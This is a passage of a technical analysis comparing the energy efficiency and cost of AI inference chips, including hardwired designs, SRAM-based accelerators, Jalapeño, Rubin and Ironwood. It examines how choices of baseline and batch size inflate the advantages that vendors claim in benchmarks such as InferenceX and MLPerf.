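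For language models, the most important property of the baseline is its batch size. *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025) reports tests in which two A100 GPUs ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They generated 97 tokens a second for one request and 1,674 for 128 simultaneous requests with longer answers, while the energy per million tokens fell from 0.63 to 0.09 kilowatt-hours. Comparing a new chip with the one-request setting therefore gives it a sevenfold energy advantage that the GPU's owner could remove by batching requests.

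Some comparisons divide a new chip's total output for all its users by a GPU's interactivity, which is its speed for one user. The resulting multiple mostly reflects how many users the new chip is serving.

### Weights in the wiring

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose the HNLPU, a set of 16 chips with the weights of gpt-oss-120b built into their wiring. The obvious way to hardwire the model's weights, about 120 billion of 4 bits each, is to give every weight its own small multiplier. That would need 176,000 square millimetres of silicon in a 5-nanometre process, or more than 200 of the largest chips a factory can print. Each chip would need its own set of photomasks, the stencils that define a chip's layers, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks would cost over $6 billion.

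The HNLPU instead uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. One output of a layer is the sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights for three inputs are 3, 5 and 3, the sum 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ equals 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂, so the circuit can add x₁ and x₃ before multiplying. Each output has 16 regions, one per weight value, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. The region adds its inputs, and a single multiplier multiplies the sum by the weight. The circuit then adds the 16 results, so each output needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

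The adding also takes little circuitry, because the inputs arrive one bit at a time. A region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1, repeat this for each following bit, and give each count its place value. The weight takes up no transistors because it is encoded entirely in where the wire goes.

This also solves most of the mask problem. The transistors and lower wiring can be identical on all 16 chips, and only the upper layers of metal, where the wires are coarser, differ. The designers don't know in advance how many inputs will share a weight value, so they give each output 106 counters with 32 inputs each, which makes 3,392 places for 2,880 inputs. The upper wiring then assigns the counters to regions. The chips share 60 of their about 70 masks, including all the masks for extreme ultraviolet light, which are the most expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that sharing cuts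 the mask cost from $480 million to $65 million. Hardwiring new weights for the same model architecture would cost $37 million in masks and $44.3 million in total.

Nobody has manufactured the HNLPU. Liu and colleagues wrote its main circuits in a hardware description language, laid them out for a 5-nanometre process and calculated power from simulated activity. They used a second simulator to model the traffic between chips. They estimated that the HNLPU would handle 249,960 tokens a second at 6.9 kilowatts, or 36 tokens per joule, which they say is 1,047 times the efficiency of an H100.

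The design's hardwired array takes up 69 per cent of each chip's area but uses only 25 per cent of its power, partly because gpt-oss-120b activates 4 of its 128 expert blocks for each token. The on-chip attention memory uses 28 per cent, the connection to HBM 20 per cent and the links between chips 16 per cent. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the array's power use would raise the chip's efficiency by another third at most.

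Despite the thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, Liu and colleagues found that the HNLPU would do only 8.57 times as much work per dollar as H100s over three years, assuming new weights every year. The initial design and manufacture would cost $184 million, while three years of electricity for eight HNLPU systems would cost $0.19 million. A January 2026 revision lowers the one-off design cost to between $59 million and $124 million and raises the gain per dollar to between 41.7 and 80.4 times. The speed and energy ratios are unchanged.

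### The HNLPU against a busy GPU

Liu and colleagues measured the H100 in this comparison at 45 tokens a second, using 2,000-token sequences and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software, and write that they tuned each system for its best throughput. For the same model and software, Nvidia's *Running a High Performance GPT-OSS-120B Inference Server with TensorRT LLM* recommends a maximum batch size of 640 on somewhat newer GPUs when throughput is the goal. At 45 tokens a second, the H100 seems to have run with little or no batching. That rate is slow even for one user, because the model uses about 5 billion weights per token, or some 2.6 GB at 4 bits, and an H100 could in principle read those weights more than a thousand times a second.

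Other tests confirm that the figure is low. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) raised the batch size on single GPUs until each request fell below 20 tokens a second. An H200 handled 128 requests at once, which implies around 2,500 tokens a second in total. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens a second per H100 when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and 2,558 when each receives 200.

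The SemiAnalysis figures include input tokens. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so only a ninth of the total, roughly 1,000 tokens a second, is output. The table below shows the HNLPU's energy advantage recalculated two ways, counting all tokens and counting only output tokens. It also includes the B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. Nvidia lists a result of 93,071 tokens a second for eight B200s in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that counts only output tokens. The calculation uses Liu and colleagues' figure of 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server, and assumes 1.8 kilowatts for a B200, an eighth of the rated power of Nvidia's own server.

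| Baseline | Tokens/s per GPU | Tokens per joule | HNLPU advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 in the HNLPU paper | 45 | 0.035 | 1,047× |
| H100, batched, output tokens only | about 1,000 | 0.77 | 47× |
| H100, batched, input and output tokens | 8,973 | 6.9 | 5.2× |
| B200, batched, output tokens only | 11,634 | 6.5 | 5.6× |

The 5.2 is a better estimate than the 47 because prompt tokens take up places in the HNLPU's 216-place pipeline just as output tokens do. With prompts eight times as long as answers, as on the GPU, only a ninth of the HNLPU's 249,960 tokens a second would be output. The B200 also processed prompts that its score leaves out, so the 5.6 is probably too high.

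A gain of about five is consistent with the physical limits for a busy server, but it comes from comparing a simulation with measured machines. The GPU tests used longer sequences than the 2,000 tokens assumed for the HNLPU, which puts the GPUs at a disadvantage, though longer sequences would slow the HNLPU too. The KV cache for 216 requests of 2,000 tokens needs about 33 GB at 16 bits by the earlier formula, or around half that because the model restricts every second layer to recent tokens. The 16 chips have 5.1 GB of on-chip memory for the cache, so most of it would have to go to HBM.

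If 216 requests share the HNLPU's 249,960 tokens a second, each gets about 1,160. That is about six times the 200 tokens a second that a batched H100 can give each user, and 26 times the paper's figure of 45. But it is less than half the 2,940 tokens a second that Liu and colleagues measured on Cerebras's public service. They report an 85-fold throughput advantage over Cerebras because they compared the HNLPU's output for all its users with the speed Cerebras gave to one. They also counted only one Cerebras wafer, but the service must use at least two, since the model's weights take about 60 GB and a wafer holds 44 GB.

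The cost estimate depends on the same 45 tokens a second, because Liu and colleagues compare eight HNLPU systems with 10,000 H100s. At SemiAnalysis's rate, about 223 H100s could do the work of the eight systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 GPUs would cost $530 million over three years, or $53,000 each. The 223 GPUs would therefore cost about $12 million, while the HNLPU systems would cost $186 million, about 16 times as much, if their weights were not changed. With the lower design costs in the revision, and everything else the same, the HNLPU systems would cost 5 to 11 times as much as the GPUs.

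Nearly all of that money is a one-off cost, so the HNLPU compares better as more systems are built. Under the original estimate, it would break even at about 126 systems if additional systems cost nothing to make. Together, those systems would process 2.7 trillion tokens a day, all with the same model.

### Taalas's HC1

The HC1 is a manufactured chip that applies the same idea. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Taalas stores the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes with a photomask. Bajic told the publication that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it, but he keeps the details secret. A separate SRAM area holds the KV cache and any adapters. As with the HNLPU, changing the weights requires changing only some of the metal layers, two in the HC1.

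The Taalas chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a 6-nanometre process. It holds the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When heise online tried the company's public chatbot, it reached almost 16,000 tokens a second. This supports the speed claim, but outsiders cannot use a chatbot to measure power or find out how many users one chip can serve at that rate. Heise noted that no independent benchmarks were available.

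Bajic says one card uses about 200 watts. A server with ten cards uses 2,500 watts, or 250 per card including the host computer. This agrees with the figure in *Taalas HC1*, from The Kaitchup, a newsletter by a contractor for the company. If one user at a time keeps the chip busy, each token takes about 15 millijoules.

Taalas compares the HC1 with GPUs that serve one user. Notebookcheck reports the company's figures as 16,960 tokens a second for the HC1 and 353 for a B200, which Taalas measured itself. By these figures, the HC1 is 48 times as fast. heise cites 230 for an H200, from Nvidia's own data. Such low GPU speeds are plausible because a GPU has to read 8 GB of weights for every token. Even at its full rated bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second, a B200 could do so only 1,000 times a second. At 353 tokens a second, a B200 would use 5 joules per token at its full share of server power,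 or about 1.7 joules if it drew a third of that while waiting for memory. For a single user, it would therefore use about 115 to 345 times as much energy per token as the HC1.

Batching changes this comparison as much as it changed the HNLPU's. Suppose a B200 with 180 GB of memory stores the same model in 8 bits and fills the rest with KV caches, each averaging 1,500 tokens at 16 bits. It can hold about 870 requests. Reading the entire memory once takes 22.5 milliseconds and produces one token for each request, so the ceiling is 39,000 tokens a second. A real server might reach half of that. Between that rate and the ceiling, the GPU would produce 1.1 to 2.3 times as many tokens as an HC1 card while using seven times the power, so the HC1 would need about a third to a sixth of the energy per token. According to heise, Taalas claims a tenth of the power of conventional GPU systems, which is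 much closer to this estimate than to the single-user ratio.

If the HC1 can interleave several users without slowing each one down, its total output exceeds 17,000 tokens a second and its advantage is larger. Running the model in 4 bits on the GPU could also change the result. The comparison isn't at equal accuracy, because the HC1 stores its weights so coarsely that its answers are less accurate. However, batching cannot bring the B200 up to the HC1's speed for each user. The B200's 870 users would each receive at most 44 tokens a second.

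The Kaitchup gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens for the HC1 and calls it 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged $0.10 for the same model. This compares an estimated cost with a selling price. At 17,000 tokens a second, $0.0075 per million tokens comes to about 46 cents per card-hour, or $12,000 over three years, if the card is never idle. The card is harder to keep busy than a GPU because it can serve only this one model and finishes a 1,000-token answer in about 60 milliseconds.

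The amount of SRAM limits the length of the conversation. Taalas hasn't said how much the chip has, but the transistor count gives a rough upper bound. If the weights take 8 billion transistors and all the others form SRAM cells of six transistors per bit, the chip has just over 0.9 GB. Llama 3.1 8B needs 131 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits, so the memory would hold about 7,000 tokens, shared among all users, while the model was designed for contexts of up to 128,000. An 8-bit cache would double the number of tokens, but the real capacity must be lower than these estimates because some of the transistors counted as SRAM have other functions.

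Larger models need more chips. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that the next generation would hold 20 billion weights per chip, and the publication estimates that the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek R1 would need about 35 cards. Each card would process a few layers and pass the results to the next over an ordinary PCI Express connection. This works because the weights stay in place and only a short list of numbers for each token moves between cards. The Kaitchup reports that a simulation of such a system produced 12,000 tokens a second per user at a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. Like the HNLPU's figures, these are simulated, and no one has yet run the model on real cards.

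### Groq, Cerebras and NorthPole

Chips that keep their weights in SRAM offer some of the speed of a hardwired chip. Each small block of memory has its own connection to nearby arithmetic units, so the chip can read all the blocks at once. Groq, which has licensed its technology to Nvidia since December 2025, combines this with a compiler that schedules every operation and transfer before the program starts. A model too large for one chip runs across many, each holding a few layers or part of a layer.

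Cerebras generates 1,936 tokens a second per user on Llama 3.1 8B, SambaNova 916 and Groq 609, according to independent measurements cited by heise. These speeds are about three to eight times that of the H200. SambaNova's chips also use external memory.

Reading the weights no longer limits these speeds. Cerebras rates the memory bandwidth of its wafer at 21,000 trillion bytes a second, enough to read the 16 GB of a 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B in under a microsecond. But at 1,936 tokens a second, each token takes 517 microseconds, or 16 for each of the model's 32 layers. The remaining time presumably goes to moving results across the wafer, waiting for earlier steps to finish, and serving other users. The HC1 needs less than 2 microseconds per layer, but it is hard to know how much of its speed comes from fixing the weights and how much from the simpler path that data take through a chip built for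 one model.

IBM's research chip NorthPole places memory beside each of its 256 cores and has no external memory for weights. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards running a language model of 3 billion weights produced 28,356 tokens a second in total, with less than a millisecond per token for each user. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token, excluding the host computer. IBM reported that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU running at its lowest latency, where batches are smallest. Like the HC1's single-user ratio, this ratio applies only to customers who need that speed.

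This speed requires a large area of silicon. An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store a bit, so a 4-bit weight takes 24, not counting the circuits that read it. The table shows how much processor area each design needs for a billion weights of about 4 bits. The figures for the SRAM chips and the H100 are based on weights filling the entire memory, with no room for the KV cache, so these chips would need more area per billion weights in service.

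| Chip | Process | Area per chip | Weight storage | Area per billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | about 800 mm² | 0.22 GB SRAM | about 1,800 mm² |
| Groq | 14 nm | about 725 mm² | 0.23 GB SRAM | about 1,600 mm² |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | 46,225 mm² | 44 GB SRAM | 525 mm² |
| HNLPU (simulated) | 5 nm | 827 mm² | 7.5 billion weights in wiring | 110 mm² |
| HC1 | 6 nm | 815 mm² | 8 billion weights in mask ROM | 102 mm² |
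| H100 | 5 nm | 814 mm² | 80 GB HBM | 5 mm², plus the memory chips |

The HC1 and the HNLPU store weights at almost the same density, although the HC1 is a finished chip and the HNLPU is a simulation by a different team using a different method. This agreement makes the HNLPU's area estimate more believable than its energy and cost ratios. For the same number of weights, both need about a fifth of the silicon of a Cerebras wafer but about twenty times the processor area of an H100, which keeps its weights in cheaper memory chips.

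An SRAM system can compete on cost only if many users share it. Patel and Singh count 576 Groq chips for a 70-billion-weight model that perhaps two H100s could hold. Even if each Groq chip cost a tenth as much as an H100, the 576 chips would need to produce about 29 times as many tokens as the two GPUs to match their chip cost per token. The group can raise its output by working on a different request in every chip at once, as the HNLPU does in its pipeline, but the KV caches of those requests have to share the scarce SRAM with the weights.

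## Shared benchmarks: specialised chips against current GPUs

In a shared benchmark, an outside organisation fixes the model and the requests, and each chip maker tunes its own system, whereas a company that runs its own test chooses the baseline. The two most important shared benchmarks for language models are InferenceX, from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, and MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons.

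### Why InferenceX produces a curve

The standard InferenceX test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Testers start with one or a few requests at a time, then repeat the test with more simultaneous requests, which raises total throughput and lowers interactivity. Engineers also try different ways of dividing the model among the chips. Each run gives one point on a graph of throughput, usually per chip, per megawatt or per dollar, against interactivity. The final curve, called a Pareto frontier, joins the points that no other setting beats on both measures.

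A claim that one chip is three times better than another therefore describes the gap between their curves at one speed, and the gap is usually different at other speeds. The curves also end at different speeds, because each chip needs some minimum time per token even with a single request. Just below its maximum speed, a chip serves very few users and its throughput is close to its lowest, so a rival whose curve extends further can be ahead by almost any factor. Beyond the slower chip's maximum speed, the ratio is undefined.

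SemiAnalysis runs the tests continuously on more than 1,000 chips that together draw about 2 megawatts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis publishes the settings and logs, so outsiders can check whether a GPU baseline was well tuned.

### What AgentX adds

Every prompt in the standard test is new, whereas a coding agent sends the model its whole history again at every step, with a little added. SemiAnalysis released AgentX in August 2026 to measure this kind of work. It replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the content anonymised and the original pauses for tools and reasoning left in. In the runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

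More than 95 per cent of the input in AgentX repeats earlier text. A system that still holds the KV cache for that text can skip its prefill, so the benchmark tests memory capacity and cache management as well as the chip's speed. Quilici and colleagues compared servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. The B300 has 50 per cent more HBM, but its server could cache about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million for the B200 server. This gap is probably wider than 50 per cent because the model's weights take up the same space in both. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server had 91 per cent of the input cached in HBM. The B200 server had 73 per cent with only 196 sessions, and had to fetch nearly 20 per cent from the host computer's slower memory.

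Agents also make many short calls, so the wait before the first token matters more than it does for a long answer. One of AgentX's measures, end-to-end interactivity, is the number of output tokens divided by the time from sending the request to receiving the last token. At 100 tokens a second, 413 tokens take about 4 seconds. If the first token also takes 4 seconds to arrive, end-to-end interactivity is only about 51 tokens a second.

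### MLPerf

Companies submit results to MLPerf and review one another's. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) counts 24 organisations and five newly available processors in the April 2026 round. That round introduced OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and a version of the DeepSeek R1 test with a tight limit on response time (MLCommons, 2026). A test with one response limit gives a buyer one point on the curve. MLPerf Endpoints, whose first results appeared in November 2026, reports whole curves. MLCommons draws them as steps because a line between two measured points can suggest performance that the system doesn't have.

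Google's custom chip Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, took part in MLPerf Training v6.1 in November. Google (2026) published ten results on Ironwood and Nvidia GPUs. The training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a set accuracy, so they compare systems at equal accuracy, but they don't measure the cost of serving the finished model. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) names AMD, Nvidia and Intel as participants in the September round of the inference tests. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) describe InferenceX as the only inference benchmark with results for Ironwood, Jalapeño, AMD's GPUs and Nvidia's Rubin, and say that Amazon's Trainium and SambaNova's chips will follow.

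### How Jalapeño works

Jalapeño's matrix engine is a systolic array, like the TPU's. It is weight-stationary, meaning each multiplier keeps one weight while the numbers for successive tokens flow past it, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the same weight again for every token in a batch. A large array leaves some multipliers idle when a model's matrices don't fill it. Shan and colleagues explain that Jalapeño can work on smaller blocks than a TPU, so oddly shaped matrices leave fewer of its multipliers idle.

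Jalapeño's memory layout is less usual. On a GPU, any core can read any address in HBM, and the data may have to cross the whole chip. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's cores and HBM into slices and gave each group of cores a short, direct path to its own slice. Programmers place the weights and the KV cache in the slice whose cores will use them. The cores combine their partial results over a dedicated network, and a second network carries all other traffic. Each core can start an operation when its data arrive, without waiting for all the others to reach the same point. These choices reduce the fixed delays that leave a GPU's memory idle when batches are small.

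The design makes more work for programmers, who have to request data early enough for it to arrive on time. Some of their hand-tuned routines are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI relies on its coding agent Codex for much of this work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that every new family of models still needs new routines, and that the team brought three open models to high performance within two months.

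Nvidia and AMD chips get better results when one group handles prefill and another handles decode. OpenAI designed Jalapeño chips to handle both, because the mix of prompt and answer tokens in real traffic keeps changing and a fixed division can leave one group idle.

OpenAI's Jalapeño has about twice the memory bandwidth per watt of Rubin, the GPU of its own generation, but very little advantage in arithmetic per watt. Its HBM4 memory supplies 15.4 trillion bytes a second at a rated power of 700 watts, or 22 billion bytes a second per watt. Blackwell GPUs read about 8 trillion bytes a second, or about 6 to 7 billion per watt at the ratings OpenAI uses (1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for its successor, the GB300). Rubin reads about 22 trillion bytes a second at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, or 10 to 12 billion per watt. In 4-bit arithmetic per watt, the revised version of Jalapeño now in manufacture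 is about level with the lower-power version of Rubin.

### OpenAI's results of August 2026

OpenAI ran the standard InferenceX test on three open models. The table counts prompt and answer tokens together, per kilowatt of rated chip power.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU compared | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Highest throughput, Jalapeño (tokens/s per kW) | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
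| Highest throughput, GPU (tokens/s per kW) | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Fastest speed per user, Jalapeño (tokens/s) | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Fastest speed per user, GPU (tokens/s) | 535 | 169 | 182 |
| Jalapeño at the GPU's fastest speed (tokens/s per kW) | 22,935 | 12,258 | 6,744 |
| GPU at its fastest speed (tokens/s per kW) | 427 | 118 | 120 |
| Ratio | 54 | 104 | 56 |

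The ratios of 54 to 104 compare the chips at the highest speed the GPU can reach. For DeepSeek R1, the GB300 processes 118 tokens a second per kilowatt at that speed, or about 165 per GPU. OpenAI gives its shortest time for a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out as 5.99 seconds, which is about 1,500 tokens a second. One user therefore occupies roughly eight or nine GPUs, while each Jalapeño chip serves nearly six users at the same speed. The factor of 104 applies to a customer who needs exactly that speed from GPUs run in that way, but an operator who wanted to save electricity would avoid this setting.

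Speculative decoding raises the maximum speed per user that a GPU can reach, but OpenAI's comparison did not use it on either chip. In July 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported a GB300 system running the same model at 300 tokens a second per user, with prompts and answers of the same length. The system could hardly have reached that speed without speculative decoding, since the GPU's limit in OpenAI's comparison was 169. With speculative decoding, 169 tokens a second is around the middle of the GB300's range, where it serves many users, so the factor of 104 would be much smaller. Jalapeño should also gain from speculative decoding, but OpenAI has published no results with it.

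The lower ratios, 1.5 to 1.9, are a better guide to how the chips compare on a busy server, but OpenAI supplied all the figures. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Jalapeño was about as accurate there as Nvidia's chips on a short arithmetic test, but Shan and colleagues did not run the full set of tests.

The table uses each chip's rated power. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 of its 700 watts on these workloads, so its measured efficiency was at least 27 per cent better than the table shows. GPUs often draw less than their rating too, but OpenAI doesn't report how much these GPUs drew. The ratings also exclude host computers, switches and cooling. Jalapeño's two-rack system needs about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 1.8 times the rating. In a separate comparison by Shan and colleagues that used the power of the whole facility, Jalapeño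 still beat Blackwell at almost every speed, even though the GPUs used speculative decoding.

The requests were short and had no history to reuse. Nobody has published AgentX results for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues warn that systems tuned for the standard test may do worse on AgentX, where results also depend on the software that routes requests and manages cached text.

Memory also accounts for part of the lead. GB200 and GB300 use HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Jalapeño has 3.3 to 3.9 times their memory bandwidth per rated watt, but at the highest-throughput settings it produces only 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt. That fits the roofline calculation, in which large batches shift the limit from memory towards arithmetic. Jalapeño's extra bandwidth helps most in the middle and upper range of speeds. On Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second per user, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño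 more than nine times ahead of the next best chip they had tested. They had not tested Rubin.

### Rubin against Blackwell

Rubin, which also uses HBM4, is the fairer comparison. Nvidia sells it as the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested a pre-production rack in July 2026 on DeepSeek R1, again with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's figures, which they had not verified, with their own results for Blackwell. They counted only output tokens and based the power figure on the whole facility.

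| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Rubin per megawatt, against GB200 in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 100 | about 2× | under 3× at low speeds |
| 150 | between 2× and 4× | about 10× |
| 200 | about 4× | about 6× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 can't reach this speed |
| 350 | GB300 can't reach this speed | GB200 can't reach this speed |

The tenfold figure that Nvidia and CoreWeave advertised holds at 150 tokens a second against a GB200 running software from a year earlier, which no buyer in 2026 would install. The ratio of 5.4 at 300 tokens a second has the same cause as OpenAI's largest ratios, because at that speed the GB300 is at the last usable point of its curve.

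Rubin's cost advantage is smaller. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the total cost of ownership per GPU-hour at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. A Rubin GPU must therefore produce nearly twice as many tokens as a GB200 before it saves money. A token on Rubin costs about two-thirds as much as on a GB200 with July 2026 software at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much from 200 to 250. At 350 tokens a second, Rubin's cost is $4.18 per million output tokens. Their throughput figures imply a cost of about $3.06 at 300 tokens a second, where the same output costs five times as much on the GB300.

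*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), published in August, reports much larger gains for Nvidia, with 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and token costs 35 times lower. Nvidia measured the throughput gain itself, on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user, and said that SemiAnalysis had yet to review the result. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300 and about twice its rate of matrix arithmetic. Larger memory and faster links between GPUs also help on long agent sessions, but a factor of 30 most likely means that the GB300 was again close to the end of its curve.

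Nvidia has made claims of this size before, announcing up to 50 times better performance and 35 times lower cost for the GB300 compared with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. On AgentX, Nvidia reports a GB300 advantage over the H200 of up to 15 times per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times with Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out that nobody has written the tuned routines that Hopper GPUs need to run Kimi K3 well, so part of the difference on that model comes from software tuning.

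#### The autumn results

Newer test results for Rubin fall between the July and August figures. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, worked with Nvidia on an early version for Rubin. In October, they reported that Rubin had 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of the GB200 on AgentX at the same speed per user (vLLM, 2026). A Rubin GPU's rated power is 1.5 to 1.9 times that of a GB200, so its throughput per rated watt is roughly four to five times as high.

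In November Nvidia published results from MLPerf Endpoints on Kimi K3 and claimed more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. A footnote by Nvidia (2026) gives both settings:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total output (tokens/s) | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| End-to-end speed per user (tokens/s) | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
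| Output per kilowatt (tokens/s) | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is 11, with each Rubin GPU serving 32 requests and each GB300 serving one. Each user had to get at least 50 tokens a second. Because MLPerf draws its curves as steps, a GB300 setting that gave users 49 tokens a second would not count, however many more users it served. This is sensible for a buyer who has to guarantee 50, but near the end of a curve the ratio depends heavily on which settings the submitter measured. The power figures don't seem to disadvantage the GB300, since 60 kilowatts for 48 GPUs is less than the rated power of the chips alone. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result is provisional.

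In July, Rubin was only about twice as good as the GB300 at fifty tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed. The new test uses a model four times the size and long agent sessions, and it counts the wait for the first token. These changes all favour the GPU with more and faster memory, and they are closer to how companies now use these models. The July factor of two may therefore be too low for agents, although one provisional result at one speed is weak evidence. For comparison, HardverFokusz.hu reports that Rubin was 95 per cent faster than the GB300 in the September round of MLPerf Inference, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of up to twofold in training.

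#### Jalapeño and Rubin

On DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's Jalapeño had 1.7 times the GB300's highest throughput per watt, and Nvidia's Rubin had about twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt at low speeds. Combining these ratios would put Jalapeño and Rubin about level for large batches. This estimate is rough because the Jalapeño ratio uses chip power without speculative decoding, while the Rubin ratio uses facility power, apparently with speculative decoding.

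Shan and colleagues compared the two chips directly, with a result more favourable to OpenAI. Without speculative decoding, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than CoreWeave's Rubin rack did with it, and almost the same number per dollar of total cost of ownership. Jalapeño could move well ahead once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, though part of any cost advantage would come from Broadcom's lower profit margin rather than the chip's design. Both chips were at an early stage. The Rubin figures date from July, and Nvidia's engineers have since improved their software, so the comparison needs repeating, preferably on AgentX.

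### Google's TPU

The TPU is less specialised than Jalapeño, since Google also uses it for training. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (September 2026) gives the first outside inference results for the Ironwood TPU. It reports that Ironwood delivers up to 50 per cent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit numbers on every chip.

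Most of that gain comes from the hourly price. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the test, *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地*, an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens a second when each user received 20 tokens a second, compared with 8,903 for a B200 and 8,925 for a B300. Ironwood was only about 5 per cent faster per chip, but it produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 per cent more than the B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 18 cents on Ironwood, 22 on the B200 and 28 on the B300. When SemiAnalysis ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GB300 chips, which Ironwood's software did not yet support, the GB300 was about 30 per cent better per dollar than Ironwood over part of the range.

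The AgentX results of November 2026 extend this to long sessions. *The Iron(wood) Throne* compares tokens per dollar for several models:

- On GLM-5.2 in 8-bit numbers, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X, at speeds from 60 to 300 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's GPUs were still cheaper when they ran the model in 4-bit numbers, at some loss of accuracy.
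- On Qwen3.5, now with prefill and decode on separate chips, Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed when both used 8 bits, and roughly matched a GB300 using 4.
- On Kimi K3, it delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and was competitive with the GB300.

These comparisons are between Ironwood and Blackwell, at the prices Google charges outside customers. Nobody has yet compared Ironwood with Rubin in the same way. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic, so some of the results depend on the number format.

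Nvidia has added a specialised chip to its own range, the Groq 3 LPX, which uses technology licensed from Groq and is combined with Rubin. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the combination generated 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The announcement doesn't include throughput per megawatt or per dollar, so the energy use and cost per token at that speed can't be worked out from it.

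### Software gains on the same hardware

Rewriting a chip's software often improves its results more than a new generation of hardware does at ordinary speeds. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with the GB200's 2025 and 2026 results. At 200 tokens a second per user, Rubin's cost per token was a fifth of the GB200's with 2025 software and a third with 2026 software. Software changes alone had therefore cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.7 in roughly a year. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5 at low speeds and between 2.7 and 5 at 150 tokens a second.

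Nvidia's MLPerf results improved by up to 1.6-fold between the April and September rounds of 2026. Nvidia's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes a test that changed only the serving methods, keeping the same 24 GB200s, model and agent traffic. Nvidia separated prefill from decode, sent each request to the GPUs that already held its cached text, moved less-used caches to other memory and added speculative decoding. Throughput per GPU rose about threefold, based on approximate readings from a graph. OpenAI's engineers more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in under two weeks, though a new chip has more obvious faults to fix.

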